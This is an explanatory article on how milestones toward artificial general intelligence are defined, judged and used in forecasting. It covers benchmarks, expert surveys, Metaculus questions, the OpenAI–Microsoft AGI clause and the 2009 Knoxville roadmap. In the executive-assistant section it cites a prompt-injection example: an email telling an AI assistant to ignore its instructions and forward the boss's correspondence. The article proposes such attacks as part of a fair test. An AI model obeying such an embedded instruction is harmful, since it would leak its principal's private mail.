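# Intermediate milestones toward artificial general intelligence: how they are chosen, why they disagree, and whether they help forecasting

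## What is a milestone toward AGI, and what is it for?

A milestone toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an achievement that someone names in advance and treats as a step toward AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Examples include passing a bar exam, proving a famous theorem, holding down an office job and building the next AI system. Researchers, companies, forecasters and governments use milestones because it is hard to predict when AGI will arrive, and hard even to recognise it.

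In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term AGI to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers felt their colleagues had put too much effort into single tasks such as chess and wanted a name for the original, broader goal. The term has no agreed meaning. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports two other views. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago, when models mastered language and could take on an open-ended set of requests. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first.

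People who survey experts needed a firmer term, so they coined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Müller and Bostrom, in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined it as a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. One expert replied that they did not know what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most" too, since it could mean most professions or the professions most people work in. Katja Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition in a 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In their version, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Stewart and colleagues reused this definition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives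 a third definition, machines that beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. When HLMI appears without a definition, it usually means the Grace version.

This looseness was evident in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test, and the society's own search found no generally accepted test. Brockman also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the briefing, as quoted by Siegler. People can't forecast when AGI will arrive if it is defined that way, but they can forecast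 whether a model will finish an eight-hour programming task four times out of five, so much of the argument about AGI is in practice about steps like that one.

### Milestones, benchmarks, definitions and triggers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, the system explores unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions in words, and has to work out what the goal is and how to reach it. A benchmark becomes a milestone when someone picks a score and declares beforehand that reaching it would be significant.

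A definition of AGI describes the final goal, and a system can pass a milestone, or a whole list of them, without reaching it. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions) and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns against reading even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

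A trigger is a milestone with a required response. OpenAI's safety rules include a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which covers models that can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reports that when OpenAI judged that Astra could reach that level, the company slowed the release to add safety testing. OpenAI could apply the rule without deciding whether Astra was AGI.

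### The main kinds

Test scores are the easiest milestones to check. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but as Steve Newman argued in *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), it lacked the memory and reliable extended reasoning that practising law requires. The exam was a proxy, an easily measured task used in place of the ability people cared about.

Another kind of milestone is a one-off feat, such as solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The company says an internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. A solution to such a problem would be hard to dismiss, but it would still be one event, and AGI Society notes that this proposed proof came from a different system than the one people were calling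 AGI. Lesser feats can be flukes. A book by a program called Racter was published in 1984, but Newman thinks it would hardly have found a publisher if a person had written it.

Routine real-world work is a stiffer demand, because the system has to perform day after day among people who may try to trick it. Newman's example is the executive assistant: AI that screens correspondence, answers routine email, manages appointments and books travel for significant numbers of people. (How many is a significant number? He admits that this one is imprecise.)

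Milestones of economic effect are based on results rather than ability, for instance whether AI is visibly displacing workers in a named job. They come late because regulation and ordinary friction can keep a capable system out of a workplace for years, though an overeager employer may also adopt a system before it is ready.

The last kind of milestone is the automation of AI research, which gets special attention because it could speed up all later progress. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, suggest watching for the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. AI companies hold the evidence for this, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, which Sarma and colleagues consider far less reliable.

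### Four uses

Newman's two reasons for setting milestones are to gauge progress toward real-world impact and to focus effort on key problems. Forecasting and rule-making are two other reasons, and a milestone that suits one of these four purposes can be useless for another.

People following progress want a measure that changes often. Newman proposed measuring the longest software project an AI can complete alone, in the hours a skilled programmer would need. The research organisation METR now tracks nearly the same quantity as a "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Fixed tests work less well for this purpose because they saturate, meaning the top systems score too high for the test to separate them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test built to be hard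 for AI, and finds that evaluations meant to last for years now saturate in months.

Forecasters care less about whether a milestone is important than about whether the question will get a clear answer soon. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question put to its regular expert panel in April and May 2026, which asked for the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments) forecast 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result brought the measure close to the December forecasts with more than seven months left, which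 is faster feedback than any forecast about AGI itself gives.

A milestone meant to focus research should be hard and something people can work on, even if it represents general intelligence badly. Chess failed as a gauge of general reasoning because mechanical search, plus some rules of thumb for judging positions, turned out to be enough to play well. Yet Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research when the term AGI was catching on, points out in Scientific American that narrow goals such as game-playing later helped to advance machine intelligence.

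Rules and contracts need wording that two parties with opposed interests will read the same way. The longest-running attempt to put AGI into a contract is the one between OpenAI and Microsoft, whose history Willison traces in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI existed, but the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle when that was. According to press reports, the companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would mean systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors, which is measurable but has little to do with intelligence. In October 2025 they agreed that OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it, and that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would last until the panel had done so (Microsoft,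 2025). Six months later they replaced that condition with a fixed date. Under the terms that Microsoft (2026) published, the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Sarma and colleagues warn against governments treating milestones as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks designed to last, and policy did not change dramatically after any one of these events. Sarma and colleagues do want concrete triggers for reassessment, such as an AI completing multiweek software projects alone. This is probably a more realistic use of milestones, since it doesn't commit officials to a particular response.

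### How to read a timeline

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date of some event. Forecasters usually summarize it as a median (the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened), a range, or the probability that the event happens by a given date.

The expert panel's organisers, for example, defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. They then asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If this happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it happens by the end of 2039, 50% by the end of 2050 and 75% by the end of 2065.

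It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the three dates apply only within the 80% of cases where the event occurs. To get the overall chance by a given year, multiply:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. A straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057. This is rough, because it combines median answers to separate questions as if one person had given them. The range matters as much as the median, because even assuming the event happens, half of the probability lies outside the 26 years from 2039 to 2065.

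The format of the question also affects the answer. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to them and averaged the curves. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and the other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. For HLMI, the first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. A five-year gap between two published medians is small compared with that 17-year difference. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which gave 2047.

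Whether to believe such numbers depends on the forecaster's calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. A single outcome shows very little, since events with a 10% chance do occur. Judging a forecaster takes many settled forecasts, and AGI will provide one at most. Short-range milestones can provide dozens, which is the main reason forecasters want them. Sarma and colleagues add that a good record on short-range, precisely worded questions does not guarantee a good record on long-range, vague ones.

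### Same beliefs, different dates

"Timelines to what?" has become a stock question among people who follow AI, as tlevin notes in *Timelines to what?* (2026). Two analysts could agree that in 2030 some company will have an internal system that can do any office job, that in 2032 it will go on sale at a price employers will pay, and that in 2040 employment statistics will show the effect. Yet one might give 2030 as their AGI timeline and the other 2040, because they are dating different events. Sarma and colleagues separate the same three stages (a capability exists, organisations deploy it, society changes) and observe that computer scientists tend to forecast the first and economists the last.

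The same beliefs can produce still more dates. For the individual tasks in their survey, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once a leading lab *could* build the system within a year if it chose to, and by that definition our analysts might say 2029. A forecaster dating "transformative" AI, meaning AI that brings about a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, has to decide whether to count a system that would take ten years to bring about that change, or only a model released a year later that would take one. The date also depends on whether the forecaster assumes that no war or deliberate slowdown gets in the way.

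Published medians differ for these reasons, in addition to any real disagreement. The AI Futures Project, in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, reports a median of 2030 for HLMI, which it defines as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, whereas the Grace definition covers all tasks.

| Source | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI better than humans at every cognitive task ("HLMI") | 2030 |
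| Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers ("HLMI") | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

These groups were different people answering at different times, so definitions cannot explain the whole spread. Definitions also cannot easily explain the gap between the two rows from Grace and colleagues, who asked researchers both questions in the same survey. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, yet the medians are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and do not know the cause. Respondents may have pictured physical labour when they read "occupation", or they may have answered about adoption despite being told to consider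 only feasibility.

tlevin would change the question altogether, and put dates on what people can still do to shape the outcome instead of on what AI can do. On that view the useful milestones are the ones that come while there is still time to act on them, and some of those may fall well before anything that deserves the name AGI.

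## How do you write a milestone that can be measured and judged?

A milestone can settle an argument only if people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether it has happened. In *Toward Better AI Milestones*, Steve Newman sets four requirements. A milestone should be clearly defined and easy to evaluate. Reaching it should indicate real impact on the economy and society. It should directly test what people care about, rather than a proxy that is easier to grade. And it should have no "degenerate solutions", ways of meeting the wording while missing the point.

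Newman wants to break a familiar cycle. Someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence. Then a program passes it, people see how the program works, and they decide that the test never required intelligence. This leads to complaints about moving goalposts, which are only partly fair because some of the tests really were poor measures of intelligence.

### Proxies, stunts and disappearing work

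Chess and the bar exam are Newman's main examples of failed proxies. Chess takes place on a closed board, and bar exam questions refer only to information in the exam booklet. Those limits make both easy to grade but also let a program succeed by methods that don't carry over to general reasoning or legal practice. Newman contrasts them with self-driving cars, which had to cope with the real world from the start. As of 2023, progress on artificial tests had often beaten expectations, while progress on driving had consistently fallen short of them.

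The first and third requirements therefore tend to conflict. For example, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) made ten predictions in January 2026 about what AI would do that year, and scored them in August. It gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of the year, and in July several AI systems got perfect scores. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. The blog's author had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and concedes that this makes them disproportionately easy for AI. This is probably because developers can train a system on any task that has a clear scoring rule.

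Degenerate solutions are a particular danger for any milestone of the form "an AI does X for the first time". Racter's 1984 book contains lines like "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow", and people bought it because a computer had written it. Programs "passed" the Turing test as early as the 1960s, mainly because the judges were unqualified. For scientific discoveries, Newman proposes excluding any result that a journal would publish only for its novelty value, and waiting for several results in different fields before concluding much.

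Milestones based on real work avoid these two problems but have another, which Newman calls self-pollution. Suppose you measure AI by the share of open issues (requests for fixes and improvements) that it can resolve in public software projects. If it can resolve 300 of 1,000 open issues, it scores 30%. People then use it to resolve those 300. It can't resolve any of the remaining 700, so its score drops to zero. When people use a better model to resolve 200 more, its score soon drops to zero too, so the measure stays near zero however good AI gets.

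Newman discusses two repairs. The first is to count the share of *closed* issues that AI resolved without human help. This share rises over time, but it lags behind and cannot be used to test a particular new system. The second is to freeze today's list of issues, but the maintainers who decide whether a fix is acceptable cannot be held constant, and solutions to old issues leak into training data. Milestones based on freelance marketplaces have the same problem because the easy jobs vanish. The milestone "AI displaces workers in job X" has it too, because employers rewrite job X around whatever AI can't yet do.

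Newman counts only two of his milestones as meeting every requirement: acing the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. Counting the Putnam is generous, since an exam result has no direct effect on the economy. It qualifies only because the final version of Newman's list accepts progress on a crucial capability instead of impact.

### What a full specification fixes

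In September 2026 the blogger Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had won NetHack, a dungeon game so hard that Kenny has never won it. As far as Kenny could determine, no language-model agent had done so before. Would this satisfy the milestone "AI can beat NetHack"? That depends on details that the four words leave open. A full specification has to settle at least these:

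- Which systems count. Newman excludes discoveries that rely on narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Astra is a general-purpose model, so it would qualify.
- The harness and the tools. Astra wrote its own harness and played with an open book, including the game's source code. Planned Obsolescence allowed only a generic harness for its video-game predictions, which might rule this out. ARC Prize follows good practice here: ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attaches the name of the harness to the score.
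- The human comparison group. "As well as a person" could mean a typical ten-year-old or a top player with 50 hours of practice. Planned Obsolescence uses the first for Pokémon and the second for the card game Slay the Spire 2.
- The success rate, and the number of trials behind it. Astra won on its third attempt.
- The cost in money or time. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, took about 112,000 steps over several months to finish Pokémon Red. A later model, Fable, finished the similar FireRed in about 50 hours. Without a limit, the two feats count the same.
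- Whether one success is enough, or the system has to do the task routinely.
- Whether the tasks are new to the system. Newman's laundry robot must work in a home that neither it nor its developers have seen.
- Who judges, and on what evidence. Kenny could link to a public game server's record of the win.
- The deadline, and what happens if nobody runs the test by then.

Whether a system reaches a milestone can depend on how many times it tries. A system that wins one game in twenty has a 90% chance of winning at least once in 45 games, so a "first ever" milestone partly measures how often people try. Requiring a minimum success rate helps only if there are enough trials. Suppose a milestone requires 80% success and the system's true success rate is 50%. With five trials, it has a 19% chance of passing by getting at least four right. With twenty trials, it needs at least sixteen, and the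 chance falls to 0.6%.

A detailed task description doesn't help much if nobody has arranged a test. Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and specified that this meant finding a time, writing the invitation, tracking replies, and ordering food and decorations within a budget. The author asked two AI models whether this had happened. Fable's verdict was that it probably had, without anyone documenting it, while the verdict from OpenAI's Sol was that it probably hadn't. The author leaned toward Sol's verdict but settled on "unclear", because AI seemed able to do each part of the job but nobody had publicly combined the parts to organise a party.

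Another prediction was that AI would write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. By August AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Readers objected that the milestone called for a paper, and the agents couldn't explain the work well enough to write one. The author, who had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, called the milestone beaten in spirit but ambiguous as written.

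### Rewriting "AI can act as an executive assistant"

Making Newman's executive-assistant milestone judgeable takes six decisions, and each of them gives something up.

1. Choose between ability and adoption. Newman's version depends on adoption, since it requires "significant numbers of people" to rely on AI assistants. A figure such as 100,000 users would make that precise, but companies hold the data and people can rely on a bad product. The rewrite below tests ability.
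2. List the work. Newman's four duties (correspondence, email, appointments and travel) will do.
3. Fix the system and its tools. Any product on general sale may enter. It gets the same accounts and spending limits as a human assistant, and nobody corrects its work before it goes out.
4. Choose the people to compare it with. Assistants with three years' experience are a reasonable group, but may they use AI themselves? If they may use the latest tools, the standard rises with every new model and the milestone spoils itself. If they may use none, the comparison is with a job that is going out of existence. A compromise is to let them use whatever their employers provided on a fixed date.
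5. Set the length, the numbers and the pass mark. Newman chose this job partly because it tests long-term memory and resistance to manipulation, such as an email telling the assistant to ignore its instructions and forward the boss's correspondence. So the trial has to last for months, and it has to include attacks.
6. Name the judges and the deadline, and keep the attacks secret from the developer.

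The result might look like this:

> By 31 December 2028, an AI system on general sale serves 40 executives for 60 working days each. It screens their correspondence, answers routine email, manages appointments and books travel, and nobody corrects its work before it goes out. It is compared with 40 human assistants who serve similar executives, each with three years' experience and the software their employer provided on 1 January 2027. The AI completes at least as large a share of requests as the assistants do, falls for no more of the testers' fraudulent messages, and costs no more than their pay. The developer has not seen the fraudulent messages beforehand. Three reviewers, named before the trial, grade the records without knowing which came from the AI. If nobody runs the trial in time, the milestone is void.

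Two strangers could probably agree on whether this had happened, but it's no longer quite what Newman had in mind. Sixty days is too short to show whether an assistant can learn an employer's habits over years. The duties leave out phone calls, tact and odd jobs nobody thought to list. Executives who volunteer for such a trial may be unusually patient with software. Above all, the test is a staged version of the job, so it has become a proxy again.

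It is also expensive, because the human side alone takes 2,400 working days, about ten years of one person's time. If nobody pays for that, the milestone could remain formally unmet even while millions of people use AI assistants every day. Something like this seems to have happened to the best-known AGI question on the internet.

### The "weakly general AI" question, clause by clause

Metaculus is a forecasting platform where people submit probability distributions over future events. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened in January 2020 and has attracted about 1,800 forecasters. It originally had "artificial general intelligence" in its title, and the page's web address still does. To count, a single unified system must do four things that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

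- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of real-time play

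The first clause refers to a contest that is no longer held. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* has to reconstruct the format from archived web pages, which run up to 2018, and notes that the organisers changed it dramatically for the last contest in 2019. It rates this clause as the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, with judges actively trying to identify the machine. Metaculus administrators have read the clause as requiring reasonably well-informed judges.

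Some system has arguably met this milestone, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. In one experiment, people picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the real human 73% of the time, but those conversations lasted five minutes, as a commenter on Manifold's *AGI When?* points out. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether language models have passed the Turing test. Metaculus has also had difficulty judging questions about the prize. It resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) as "Ambiguous", and *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* closed with forecasters at 60% and still had no verdict in December 2024.

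The Winograd clause tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick judged in February 2026 that GPT-3 had met this clause, GPT-4 the SAT clause and GPT-4.5 the Turing clause, which left only the Atari game. Both exam-like clauses are now outdated as tests of ability, since AI systems get perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad.

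Even so, a system could fail the SAT clause despite being far better at mathematics than the clause requires. Some published copies of the question also require that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams, while others leave this out. The limit made sense in 2020 as a guard against memorisation, but it is hard to check for a model trained on a large part of the internet, and such a model probably doesn't meet it.

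People most often blame the delay on the *Montezuma's Revenge* clause. One trader on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it solely because of the game and the "unified system" requirement. whybyfire's blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the question had been "resolved in spirit" for years and that this game was keeping it open. The blogger also tried Operator, OpenAI's early computer-using agent, on video games and found that it struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours.

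The wins at Pokémon and NetHack make it more likely that a current system could pass the *Montezuma's Revenge* clause, but they don't show that one has. Both games are longer and more complicated, but they wait for the player to move, whereas *Montezuma's Revenge* needs well-timed jumps.

The question requires a "unified" system, to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. The system should be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem, for example, or report its progress during the game. Mollick's list credits three different models with passing one test each. A 2026 model can presumably do what GPT-3 and GPT-4 did, but someone still has to run one system through all four tests.

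That is probably why the question was still open in late October 2026. No laboratory has much to gain from recreating a defunct chatbot contest or spending 100 hours on an Atari game from 1984, and none has to try.

### Did the forecasts move because of AI or because of the wording?

The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported a median of January 2026 when 747 people had made forecasts. The median had been October 2042 about a year earlier and 2050 in early 2020. Since the end of 2024 it has drifted later. The table compares it with the median for the stricter "general AI" question, described below. Brackets show the 25th to 75th percentile range, where available.

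| Date of the snapshot | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 (September 2025 to May 2029) | |
| February 2025 | 2026 (2025 to 2029) | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| 30 June 2025 | 7 February 2027 (November 2025 to December 2029) | |
| Mid-October 2025 | 15 August 2027 (March 2026 to March 2031) | October 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 |
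| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

In early 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was still in 2026, but by the end of June it was in 2027. Over the full 22 months, the forecast moved almost eleven months later. AI didn't get worse in that time, so the shift needs another explanation.

Much of the answer is that a median forecast moves later as dates pass without the event happening. In December 2024 forecasters gave the event a 50% chance of happening by 14 October 2026 and a 75% chance by 8 May 2029. Someone who learned nothing more about AI and only ruled out dates as they passed would have eliminated the first half of that distribution by late October 2026. Their new median would be the old 75% point, May 2029. The actual median was September 2027, 20 months earlier. This comparison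 is rough, because the crowd changed and people update at different times. But it suggests that news about AI moved the forecast earlier while the lack of a resolution moved it later, and the lack of a resolution is due in large part to the wording.

On 26 October 2026, the 25% point in the last row was 23 September 2026, so forecasters were placing at least a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed. Some may not have updated their old forecasts. Others may believe that a qualifying system already exists and that Metaculus will eventually backdate the answer. This second group would be forecasting Metaculus's ruling, and their numbers would have little to do with future progress in AI.

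*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) posed the stricter question seven months after the first one opened. Its tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans", not easy for a typical graduate. A copy of the same name on Manifold, a prediction market, preserves an older version of the full text. In that version, the Turing test lasts two hours and includes images and audio, and the judges are told to try to identify the machine. The system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions. It must also average 90% on a wide-ranging set of exam questions and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try. A single demonstration is enough for the Turing test and the model car.

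This specification is better in some ways. It sets the length of the conversation and the judges' goal, and it does not depend on a prize that someone else runs. The model car also adds physical work, which the weaker question leaves out.

Between October 2025 and October 2026, the median forecast for general AI moved almost three years earlier, while the median for weakly general AI moved 19 days later. If both forecasts had depended only on what AI can do, both should have moved earlier. Part of the difference arises because the passage of time pushes back a near median more than one that is years away. The rest fits the view that the weaker question was held up by its own resolution criteria.

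The wording of the stricter question has also changed. The older text also required at least 75% on every subject in the exam set, but the version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* captured in February 2026 has no such minimum. Removing the minimum made the question easier to satisfy, so it can't explain why the median moved more than three years later during 2025, from the April 2030 that Metaculus showed in February 2025. It also can't explain the later fall from 2033 to 2030, because the minimum was already gone when the median was April 2033. That fall probably reflects what AI did in 2026. The rise in 2025 is harder to explain, which is a reason not to read too much into any one snapshot.

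### Who rules on success?

The general-AI question resolves at the first of three events: a direct demonstration of one system meeting all the criteria, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system can meet them, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. The second route is easier because it requires no witnessed demonstration of tasks such as building a model car, but it relies on companies that benefit from the claim. The developers must still claim that their system can pass particular tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Brockman suggesting, when he launched Astra, that people looking back in a couple of years would say AGI was created "about this time". That remark would not resolve the question, because he did not say that Astra could meet these criteria.

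Letting experts decide whether a milestone has been met also leads to disputes. The Manifold market on "weak AGI" would resolve yes only if "industry experts" agreed, and one person refused to bet because they thought industry experts were biased.

OpenAI and Microsoft faced the same problem with far more money at stake. Under the agreement they announced in October 2025, the expert panel's verdict would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology also lasted only until AGI, according to the passage that Willison quotes. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, explains that Microsoft's access to confidential research methods was to end with the panel's verdict or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain if the panel reached its verdict early, while Microsoft stood to gain from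 a delay.

An independent panel is a sensible answer to that conflict of interest, but it needs criteria to apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* found that the announcement gave no clear definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no indication of who would sit on it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a strong reason to seek a ruling but no published test, while Metaculus had published detailed tests that nobody had a reason to run. Huxiu reports that the two companies confirmed in a joint statement in February 2026 that the definition and the procedure had not changed.

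Two months later the companies agreed that the payments would run through 2030 regardless, so no verdict was needed. The terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 27 April 2026 also cap the total. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The companies say the amendment simplifies the partnership, and it probably does, because a fixed end date is not open to dispute.

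## How have groups of experts chosen and voted on milestones?

The expert panel in the OpenAI and Microsoft agreement would have ruled on a milestone that the two companies had already chosen. Other groups of experts have tried to choose milestones themselves. A group should produce a better list than one researcher, because each member notices things the others miss. But someone has to decide whom to invite, how to merge overlapping suggestions and how to settle disagreements, and each of these decisions can change which milestones end up on the list.

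### Knoxville, 2009

In October 2009 Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel gathered AGI researchers at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to start on a roadmap. *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's account written for Foresight the following week, says the main problem was that nobody really knew how intelligence works or which parts of it are essential. So the participants began by listing tasks that a general intelligence could do and no hand-coded program could.

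Adams, Arel and colleagues published the results in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). Most of the twelve authors built AI systems, using very different approaches. Goertzel led OpenCog, a software framework for general intelligence. Arel worked on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, while Stuart Shapiro and John Sowa had spent much of their careers on representing knowledge in logical form. Joscha Bach designed cognitive architectures, which are blueprints for a whole artificial mind. Matthew Schlesinger had trained as a developmental psychologist.

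They took their goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, who wanted systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do for pay. They also borrowed and tightened a list of requirements from the researchers Laird and Wray. For example, the test environment had to be open, so that a system could not rely on a fixed library of objects and events, and new tasks could not require reprogramming the system.

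A technology roadmap normally runs from a known starting point to an agreed result. The Knoxville group had trouble with both, since each approach to AGI assumed a different starting point. They instead mapped the territory first, using human childhood, and then placed milestones on it, leaving open which route to take.

One axis of the map follows Jean Piaget, who described four stages in the development of an individual child's thinking. Up to about age two, children learn to perceive and move. From two to six, they can picture things and use language, but can't yet combine these ideas with consistent logic. From six to adolescence, they master basic logic and arithmetic, and after that they can reason about hypothetical events. The other axis follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised the role of other people and culture. It runs from internalisation (talking out loud turns into silent thought),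 through the "zone of proximal development" (things a child can do with help but not yet alone), to the use of inherited tools such as books and calculators. Full human-level intelligence is in the far corner, where both kinds of development are complete.

The group also listed 14 areas of competence: perception, actuation (moving and using tools), attention, memory, reasoning, planning, learning, communication, social interaction, motivation, emotion, modelling oneself and others, building and creating, and working with quantities. Adams and colleagues call the list intuitive and say cognitive science could not supply a rigorous one. The list was meant to stop people from choosing a convenient test environment and then testing only what that environment made easy. A full set of tasks for any scenario had to cover all 14 areas.

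### The seven scenarios

The group defines a scenario as a set of tasks and the environment in which the system does them. The article refers to seven scenarios but describes only six under their own headings. The seventh is presumably Nilsson's employment test, which appears at the far corner of the map.

| Scenario | What the system has to do | How people would judge it |
|---|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn many games, including ones its developers have never seen, from picture, sound and controller | Scores, and the time taken to learn |
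| Preschool | Play, build, talk and move among others, as a robot or in a virtual world | Variants of tests that psychologists give to young children |
| Reading | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum, picture books included | The usual school assessments |
| Story and scene comprehension | Retell a story as a film sequence, or a film in words | Comparison with children given the same material |
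| School | Join a real high-school class through a virtual classroom | Academic progress, study habits and surveys of classmates |
| The Wozniak test | Make coffee in a stranger's house | Whether the coffee arrives, made to the householder's taste |
| Nilsson's employment test | Learn any of the jobs people do for pay | Not specified |

Some of these are more demanding than they look. One preschool task tests whether the system understands that other people can hold false beliefs. Sam sees Ben put a ball in a red box, then leaves the room. While Sam is away, Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and the system has to work out where Sam will think it is. The reading scenario requires judgement as well as comprehension, since schoolchildren learn to ask what an author was trying to do and whether the book is fair.

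The school scenario, by contrast, makes one part of the problem easier by giving the system a description of the classroom in symbols, so it needs neither sight nor hearing. If software can't produce the description, hidden staff may do it, but the students aren't supposed to know about them.

The Foresight account describes the coffee test, which its writer proposed. The name comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot starts at the front door and has to explain itself, get invited in, find the kitchen, figure out the equipment and serve the coffee in another room. It may ask the householder questions, but nobody may physically help it.

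Foresight argues that a programmer could hand-code most of the skills, but that building a coffeemaker into the robot would be much cheaper, so the only economical way to pass the test is to build a robot that can learn any household chore. The argument is clever, but it works only if nobody would overpay to win, and a company that wanted the publicity might.

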